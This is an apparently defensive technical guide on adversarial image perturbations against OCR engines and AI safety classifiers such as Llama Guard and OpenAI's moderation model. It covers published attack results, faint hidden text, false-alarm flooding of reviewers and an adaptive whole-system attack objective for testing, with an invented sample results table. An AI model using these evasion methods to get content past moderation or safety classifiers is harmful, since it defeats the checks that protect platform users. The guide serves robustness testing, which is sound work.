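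A separate text detector can reveal many of the recogniser's omissions. Software can estimate how many characters to expect in each text area by measuring its size. If characters are on average half as wide as the line is high, a line w pixels wide and h pixels high contains about 2w/h characters. A line 600 pixels wide and 30 pixels high should contain about 40. If the recogniser returns only three, the platform can hold the image.

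Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, of which 300,000 contain writing. The recogniser returns too little text for 1% of these because of blur, decorative lettering or an unsupported script. Another 100 images contain attacked text that the recogniser misses, and the detector finds writing in 80 of them. A second OCR engine can read four fifths of the harmless images that the first cannot.

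| Policy when text seems to be missing | Attacked images published | Harmless images held |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the image | 100 | 0 |
| Hold it for a person | 20 | 3,000 |
| Try a second OCR engine, then hold it if text is still missing | 20 | 600 |

The last row assumes that the second engine either reads the attacked text correctly, so the policy model can flag it, or also returns too little text. Holding images is reasonable for a service where a missed threat could do serious harm, but a platform for holiday photos might publish them immediately and check them afterwards.

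This rule would more often hold harmless images from people who write by hand or in a script the OCR engine reads poorly. A platform should make sure its OCR supports its users' languages before it treats missing text as suspicious.

The detector should be separate from the one inside the OCR engine, because an engine can't report a missing transcription for text it never detected. A separate detector can still fail, as Deng and colleagues showed with their background pattern, but it forces an attacker to defeat another component and also catches ordinary OCR failures.

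A filter needs a separate rule for technical errors because, according to OpenAI's moderation guide, a result can contain an error message instead of scores. Software that treats a missing score as 0 would approve every image during an outage. The log should have separate entries for images without text, images with text that the OCR failed to read, and failed requests.

### What current safety models cover

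A model that accepts images doesn't necessarily check the text in them. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a model based on GPT-4o that scores images in six categories covering violence, self-harm and sexual content. The model scores only text in its other categories, including hate, harassment and advice on committing crimes, and returns 0 for them if a customer sends an image alone.

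A hateful slogan in a photograph can therefore get a hate score of 0 without any perturbation. The customer must extract the slogan with OCR and submit it as text to have it checked for hate. The response includes a field listing the input types to which each score applies, so software can distinguish a category that scored low from one that the model did not assess.

Even with perfect OCR, a filter can still make mistakes because its text policy model is imperfect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for text as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The document gives no accuracy figures for images, with or without perturbations.

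*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2025) describes a four-billion-parameter model that judges an image against a written policy. Google trained it for sexual, dangerous and violent content, and its recall on an internal benchmark was between 89.7% and 91.9%. On relabelled images from an outside benchmark, it wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless images as dangerous and 4.1% as violent.

The ShieldGemma Team explicitly excluded harm that arises from combining a picture with text laid over it, so the model is a poor substitute for OCR. Its training data included "adversarial" images, but these were borderline cases that an earlier model had misjudged. Neither benchmark tested pixel perturbations.

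Meta's Llama Guard models check conversations between a user and an AI assistant. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 assesses an image together with the user's text and is not designed to classify an image alone. Meta optimised it for English. A platform could supply the OCR output as the accompanying text, but it would have to test this itself.

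Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the test set. The model card hosted by NVIDIA gives Llama Guard 4 a recall of 41% and a false-alarm rate of 9% for conversations with a single image. That recall is 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which implies about 31% for the older model. But Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, reported a recall of 91.6% for the older model on the same task, classifying an assistant's replies. The newer figures weight every harm category equally, and differences between the test conversations probably matter too. A platform therefore has to measure recall on its own kind of images.

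### Tests with perturbed images

Among these developers' publications, only the paper by Chi and colleagues reports results under pixel perturbation. They ran white-box PGD attacks on 100 harmful conversations that included images. The table shows how many the model classified as safe:

| What the model classified | No attack | ε = 8 | No limit on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message and image | 21% | 70% | 82% |
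| The assistant's reply | 6% | 22% | 27% |

The second task was much harder to attack because the model relied mainly on the text of the reply, which the attacker did not change. This helps the operator of an AI assistant, who can check both the message and the reply, but not a platform that publishes photographs, which has no reply to check. Chi and colleagues recommend checking both the message and the reply, training on attacked images, and adding a text-only safeguard.

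They call these results an upper bound for practical attacks, since their attacker had the model's parameters and knew the assistant's reply. The test also wasn't limited to images of writing, so it doesn't measure how often a perturbation hides text.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) included random noise as a control for its attacks, which several of the OCR studies did not. The perturbation budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 brightness levels. The paper tested each classifier only on images it had classified correctly before the change. The DeepFool attack, in the last column, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

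| Classifier | Correct under random noise | Under PGD | Under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned for image safety | 98.6% | 92.6% | 93.6% |

Q16 screens for a broad range of harmful content, and NudeNet screens for nudity. The first four rows cover real-world photographs, and the last covers a mix of real and AI-generated images. Random noise had almost no effect, so the failures came from optimising the perturbation.

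Fine-tuning LLaVA on labelled safe and unsafe images appears to have made it far more robust, even though the training did not include attacked images. But the perturbations were less than a third as large as the smallest that Chi and colleagues used, and Llama Guard 3 Vision is also a fine-tuned safety model. LLaVA's robustness may not hold at ε = 8 or against an attack designed for the fine-tuned version.

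*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that imperceptible perturbations can make vision-language models give images inflated safety scores, which suggests that the weakness persists.

Attackers don't always need such calculations. Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, added semi-transparent white areas to photographs of weapons but left the weapons recognisable to people. General object detectors from Microsoft and Google failed on 52% and 36% of 50 images. Two services built to detect weapons, Sightengine and PicPurify, failed on only 9% and 2%. The test was small and dates from 2021, but it suggests that a specialised detector may be better for judging images directly.

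### Flagging an image if either model flags it

The simplest way to combine the OCR branch with an image model is to flag an image if either one flags it. A violation gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If each model misses 10% of violations and the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If one perturbation affects both models, the second may miss everything the first misses, in which case the pair misses 10%. If the second model misses 40% of the violations that the first misses, the pair misses 4%.

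A harmless image has to pass both models, so using two models raises the false-alarm rate. If each model has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

The gain from 10% to 1% also assumes that both models can detect the same violation. The image model detects no violation in the garden, so if the OCR branch misses 10% of threats, the pair still misses about 10%, and the image model adds only false alarms. *UnsafeBench* describes a common practice of flagging an image if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Q16 doesn't cover sexual content, so only NudeNet can flag it, and PGD defeated NudeNet every time. Across the categories they cover, Q16 and NudeNet together had an F1 score of 0.665 without any attack.

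For hate, the same benchmark gives error rates for two models that do overlap. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. If their errors were independent, flagging every image that either model flags would cut the misses to 4.4% but flag 52% of the harmless images. In practice, both models missed 58 hateful images, including some with well-known neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

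An attack can raise each model's miss rate above 10%, as one did for Llama Guard 3 Vision, and can also make both models fail on the same image. Jia and colleagues used the same method to degrade both Google's explicit-content filter and its OCR, though on separate sets of images.

This risk is greater when a safety model shares components with the assistant it protects. According to Meta, Llama Guard 4 uses the same vision encoder as the Llama 4 assistants it was designed to protect, so a perturbation that disrupts the encoder's output could affect both. Chi and colleagues argue that a safety model adds protection because an attacker has to get past both it and the assistant, but a shared encoder could weaken that protection. A safety model with an unrelated encoder would probably be a better second check, for the same reason that a vote among unrelated OCR engines is more reliable.

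Raising the thresholds to control false alarms can cancel the benefit of combining two models. To keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%, each model's rate has to fall to about 0.5%. Suppose this raises each model's miss rate from 10% to 15%. The pair then misses 2.25% of violations if the models fail independently, but 15% if they miss the same ones, which is worse than the 10% missed by one model at its original threshold.

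### Text that a machine reads and a hurried person misses

OCR can also read text that people miss. Borkar and Chen added text to photographs in almost the same colour as the background behind it. In one example, the letters had a value of 245 in all three colour channels, and the white background had a value of 255. In 90% of 40 images, Google's OCR read text that people did not notice when they looked only briefly.

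Borkar and Chen don't report how many people looked at the images or for how long. They also adjusted the size and colour of the text while checking Google's output, so the 90% figure applies to those tuned images and not to faint text in general. The result does show that an OCR service can read print that a reviewer overlooks.

Hidden text in an image can cause a content filter to raise a flag that seems to have no cause. For example, someone might repost a landscape without knowing that it contains a hidden insult. The policy model flags the text, but the reviewer sees only a landscape and the user doesn't know what to appeal. A reviewer who assumes the text is an OCR error might also approve an image in which someone deliberately hid a message.

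The platform can reduce this confusion by measuring the contrast inside each word's bounding box. If the letters and background differ by only 10 brightness levels, the software can stretch the range from 245 to 255 across the full scale, which makes the letters black on white. The reviewer then sees the original image, the enhanced crop and the transcription side by side. Low contrast doesn't prove bad intent, since watermarks and faded stamps have it too. The software should therefore label the text as hard to see and leave the decision to the reviewer.

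### Human review and its cost to lawful users

OpenAI advises customers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It suggests using the detailed scores to send items to human reviewers, and warns that score-based rules may need recalibrating when the model changes.

Suppose 1,000 of the platform's million daily images break its policy, and each model misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. One model would flag 900 violations and 9,990 harmless images. If the platform flags an image whenever either model does, and the models' errors are independent, it would flag 990 violations and 19,880 harmless images, or about 110 more harmless images for each additional violation. At 30 seconds per flagged image, daily review time would rise from 91 hours to 174.

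If one perturbation defeats both models, the second model catches none of the attacked images that the first missed, but it still adds false alarms on lawful users' images.

The platform can reserve its strictest response for images that both models flag:

| Result | Violations | Harmless images | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag the image | 810 | 100 | Block it and offer an appeal |
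| One model flags the image | 180 | 19,780 | Send it for human review |
| Neither model flags the image | 10 | 979,120 | Publish it |

Even in the first row, 11% of the blocked images are harmless, so users need a quick way to appeal. In the second row, fewer than 1% of the images break the policy, so holding all of them would delay almost 20,000 lawful posts a day. The platform could hold only those with a high score in a serious category, and publish the others while they wait for review.

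Besides causing delay, review exposes flagged images to a stranger, and these may include medical letters or private messages. If a crop of the text is enough for a decision, the reviewer doesn't need to see the whole page. Some material needs a separate procedure. OpenAI, for example, tells customers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material to its general moderation model, and offers approved organisations a dedicated classifier.

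Attackers may also want false alarms, which could get lawful images removed or fill the review queue. Chi and colleagues considered making a safe conversation look unsafe but thought it did not seem a useful goal. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) treats this as a more serious threat and tests four safety models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, against an attack designed to cause false alarms.

The either-model rule makes this attack easier because fooling one model is enough to trigger a false alarm, while hiding a violation requires fooling both. If a platform automatically suspends accounts after a single flag, an attacker could use false alarms to silence other people. Requiring a reviewer to approve each suspension means that a false flag alone can't suspend an account. Ordering the review queue by likely harm instead of arrival time also makes it harder to bury urgent cases under false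 alarms.

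## Testing whether a defended system holds

A defence can stop every published attack and still fail against one designed to defeat it. An operator therefore has to test the complete system both with an attack that ignores the defence and with one that accounts for it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, reports that many proposed mitigations failed against stronger attacks. Tramèr and other researchers, for example, defeated 13 defences with attacks adapted to them.

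NIST lists three kinds of mitigation that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. An OCR system that uses them still needs testing, because its cleaning steps, voting and text checks can fail separately.

The procedure described here is for a system that the tester owns, or whose operator has agreed to the test.

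### Permission from the cloud provider

The operator's consent to testing doesn't cover a cloud service the system calls. Google prohibits customers from testing its cloud services to find limitations or vulnerabilities unless their agreement expressly permits it. According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers don't have to notify Google before penetration testing their own cloud infrastructure, but the acceptable use policy still applies. Sending perturbed pages to Cloud Vision to see what it misreads appears to be the kind of test Google prohibits.

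AWS lets customers run penetration tests on their own resources without approval but doesn't permit security assessments of AWS services themselves, such as Textract. Microsoft's rules, which cover AI services, are more permissive. Microsoft encourages customers to test the robustness of AI models within their own accounts but prohibits automated tests that generate excessive traffic. Its example is bypassing restrictions and prompts, so a tester should ask Microsoft whether pixel perturbations also qualify.

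These terms change, so a tester should read the current version just before the test and keep a copy. An earlier version of Google's list of prohibited uses had no clause on testing, and Google (2026) marks its policy of 9 February as no longer current.

A tester who doesn't have the provider's permission to send perturbed images can still check how the rest of the system handles a mistake by the cloud engine. Test software can replace the engine's response with a false one, such as a total of "1,950.00" with a confidence of 0.98, and pass it to the remaining checks. The test shows whether those checks would stop that error, but not how often an attacker could cause it.

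### Before the first attack

The tester first writes down the harm the defence should prevent. For an invoice system, this might be "the system pays an amount other than the printed one, and nobody reviews it". By that definition, a garbled total that stops the payment is a nuisance but not a successful fraud. For a moderation filter, the harm might be publishing a photograph with a readable threat on it.

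The test pages should be a random sample of what the system receives, including phone photographs and faint scans. The tester needs a separate set of pages for adjusting the defence, since thresholds tuned on the test pages will look better than they are. Han and colleagues calibrated their question-answering attacks on five pages and left those pages out of the evaluation. The test should also run on a copy of the payment system that can't send money.

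Next, the tester sends every clean page through the system several times and records the accuracy, the false alarms and any variation between runs. Sun and colleagues plan ten runs per page. Suppose the system misreads a clean amount in 2% of runs, independently. If the tester submits each attacked page ten times and counts any misreading as a success, the attack would appear to succeed on about 18% of pages even if it did nothing (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). Clean and attacked pages therefore need the same number of runs and the same scoring rule.

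The scoring rule also has to specify which part of the output counts. DeepSeek-OCR can return text with or without page coordinates. Sun and colleagues score the output without coordinates, because small coordinate shifts would otherwise count as reading errors.

Finally, the tester sets the pass marks before the test, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find marks that the system meets. For example, the system may pay a wrong amount on at most 1% of attacked invoices and hold at most 2% of clean ones. Sun and colleagues fixed their success threshold in advance and also plotted how the success rate changes with the threshold, so readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

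### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

| Control | False conclusion without it |
|---|---|
| Clean page, sent repeatedly | The attack changed the text, when the output varies anyway |
| Random noise of equal size | The attack found a special weakness, when any speckle causes the same errors |
| JPEG compression alone | The perturbation caused errors that came from saving the file |
| Blur alone | The engine is vulnerable to calculated changes, when it simply can't read soft print |
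| People reading the attacked page | The engine misread the page, when the perturbation changed what the page shows |
| Blank page and very heavy noise | The system withstood the attack, when the scoring software can't register a failure |

Sun and colleagues plan to check the software for bugs using a blank white page and noise with ε = 64. If the software reports good accuracy on the blank page, it has a bug.

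Random noise with the same ε as the attack can still change the image less. PGD often pushes pixel values to the limit, and if every value changes by 8, the root-mean-square (RMS) change is 8. Noise drawn evenly from the range −8 to 8 has an RMS of 8/√3, or about 4.6. Choosing −8 or +8 at random for each value gives an RMS of 8, but on pure white paper half of those changes are lost because no value can exceed 255. The RMS then falls to 5.7, while an attack that only darkens the paper can still reach 8.

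The tester should therefore match the size of the random noise to the size of the adversarial perturbation, measuring both in the saved files. Han and colleagues did this for their watermark, aiming for a difference of no more than 1% after rounding, and used three random patterns per page. In one set of experiments, 2,397 of 2,400 noise images met this tolerance. They kept the other three in the results, which avoids selecting pages after the fact.

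Tests should apply JPEG compression at the same quality setting as the real system. Compression can push some pixel changes beyond ε, so the report should state whether ε applies before or after compression. If the attack uses a watermark, the test should include an ordinary watermark in the same place as a further control.

To test readability, Han and colleagues showed volunteers only one version of each page, without telling them which pages had been attacked. The volunteers said whether they could read all the text but didn't transcribe it, so someone who saw a clear "9" where the original had a "4" would still answer yes. In a test of invoices, testers should ask people to type the amount they see, and shouldn't count the attack as successful on a page where someone types the attacker's amount.

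### Wrong fields and empty outputs

A single wrong digit barely changes a page's CER, so the tester should count wrong amounts, dates and account numbers separately. It also helps to record how often the system reads any wrong amount, how often it reads the attacker's chosen amount, and how often it pays a wrong amount. An untargeted attack may produce more wrong amounts than a targeted one but get fewer of them paid, because the checks catch many of them.

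Each count needs a clear denominator. Han and colleagues counted successes only among questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page, which left 5,081 of 5,349 questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 4,919 for InternVL2.5. This avoids counting mistakes the model already made as successful attacks. But it also removes pages that are hard to read, which may be the easiest to attack. A payment test should therefore also report wrong payments as a share of all attacked pages.

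Tests should count empty outputs separately because an empty output usually stops a payment but can let an image past a moderation filter. Sun and colleagues don't count an empty output as a successful untargeted attack, so a crash isn't mistaken for altered text. That rule works when testing for forged amounts, but in a test of a moderation filter it would exclude attacks that succeed by producing no text.

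When Han and colleagues attacked the document parser MinerU2.5, it found no layout on 37 of 200 pages. The average edit distance alone doesn't distinguish those pages from pages full of wrong words.

An empty response may also come from a network fault, so the tester can resend the same file and record a technical failure if the text then appears. Han and colleagues didn't count infrastructure failures as successful attacks, but they scored a page as empty output when they had verified that an attack made the parser fail.

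### How many pages to test

If an attack succeeds on a share p of pages, the chance that it fails on all of n independent pages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The DeepSeek-OCR pilot had nine pages (n = 9), and 0.05^(1/9) is 0.717, so the true success rate could be as high as 28%.

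| Attacked pages, with no successes | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 pages, 3/n approximates the limit well. A single success in 300 pages raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and a tester who expects one success would need 473 pages to keep it at 1%. The tester should choose the number of pages in advance rather than adding pages until the result looks acceptable.

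Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can submit 100 different invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of causing at least one wrong payment.

The formula also assumes that pages are independent. Suppose the 300 invoices come from ten suppliers, each using one template, and all invoices with the same template give the same result. The test then has only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%. Adding more suppliers would help far more than adding more invoices from each.

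Han and colleagues had a similar problem because several questions referred to the same page. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, and kept each page's questions together in every sample. A bootstrap can't replace the formula when there are no successes, because every new sample also has none, so the estimated range is 0% to 0%.

These limits apply only to the attack that the tester ran. Even if a weak attack fails on 3,000 pages, a stronger one may still succeed.

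### Attacking the whole system at once

Testing each defence separately can give a very misleading estimate of how well they work together. If cleaning, a second engine and an arithmetic check each stop 90% of attacks, 0.1% of attacks get past all three if the defences fail independently, but 10% do if they fail on the same attacks. An attacker who designs the perturbation for the complete system may succeed even more often.

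In an adaptive test, one perturbation therefore has to defeat everything together. The tester first chooses a false text t′ that passes the output checks, so a false total needs hours and line amounts to match. The attack then looks for an image that solves

minimise the average over r of Σⱼ L(fⱼ(Pᵣ(x′)), t′), subject to max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε,

where fⱼ is engine j and Pᵣ is the cleaning step with random setting r. If an engine receives the original scan, its term omits P. BPDA and EOT, the techniques for getting past non-differentiable and random preprocessing, make this calculation possible. If a detector assigns the page a suspicion score, the tester adds a penalty for any score above the alarm threshold.

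An attack's success depends only on the final result. If two engines misread an amount as "1,950.00" but a mismatch with the purchase order stops the payment, the attack has failed, though the tester should record how far it got.

An attack may fail only because it has a fault. The same code should succeed often with the defence turned off, and almost every time with no limit on ε, because the attacker could then replace the page with a different invoice. The tester should also try several random starting points and count the attack on a page as successful if any of them works, since a real attacker needs only one. After all these attempts, the perturbation in the final file must still be within the limit on ε. An early evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere* got this wrong.

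A failed attack on a closed engine is weaker evidence of security than a failed attack on one the attacker can inspect, because an attacker with a better surrogate model or more queries might succeed. Testers should report which components the attacker could inspect and how many queries the attack used, including those that returned nothing.

The test should also include crude alterations, because a system that resists PGD but fails when someone blurs one line isn't ready for use. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by fairly simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring rather than by optimisation. The sample could not include attacks that the detector had confidently misclassified, so it doesn't show that real attackers never optimise.

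### Retesting after a model update

An operator can watch for unannounced model updates by sending the same clean pages every week and comparing the text and confidence scores with stored results. If two of 300 pages normally differ but 20 differ one week, something has probably changed. If an update alters the text on 1% of pages, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected page.

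After a change like this, the operator should test again with newly calculated perturbations, since the old ones may no longer suit the model. If the provider offers a new model for trial before making it the default, the operator can run the test then. Changes to the cleaning step, the second engine or the alarm thresholds also require a new test.

### A sample results table

All the figures in this table are invented. They describe 300 invoices from different suppliers. The CER, wrong amounts and empty outputs are for the main engine, while the last two columns give the whole system's decision.

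| Condition (invented data) | CER | Wrong amount | Empty output | Held for review | Wrong amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4% | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Random noise of equal size | 0.6% | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| JPEG alone | 0.5% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Blur alone | 2.1% | 9 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Attack on the main engine only | 1.2% | 141 | 6 | 151 | 0 |
| Attack on the whole system | 0.9% | 64 | 2 | 57 | 12 |

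Blur has the highest CER but causes no wrong payments, while the attack on the whole system causes 12 with less than half that CER. The whole-system attack produces fewer wrong amounts than the attack on the main engine because fooling every component at once is harder, but some of those wrong amounts pass all the checks.

This system fails the 1% pass mark because the adaptive attack succeeds on 4% of invoices, and the true rate could be as high as 6.4%. It would have passed if the tester had attacked only the main engine, since that attack had no successes in 300 attempts, which puts the upper limit on its true success rate at just under 1%.
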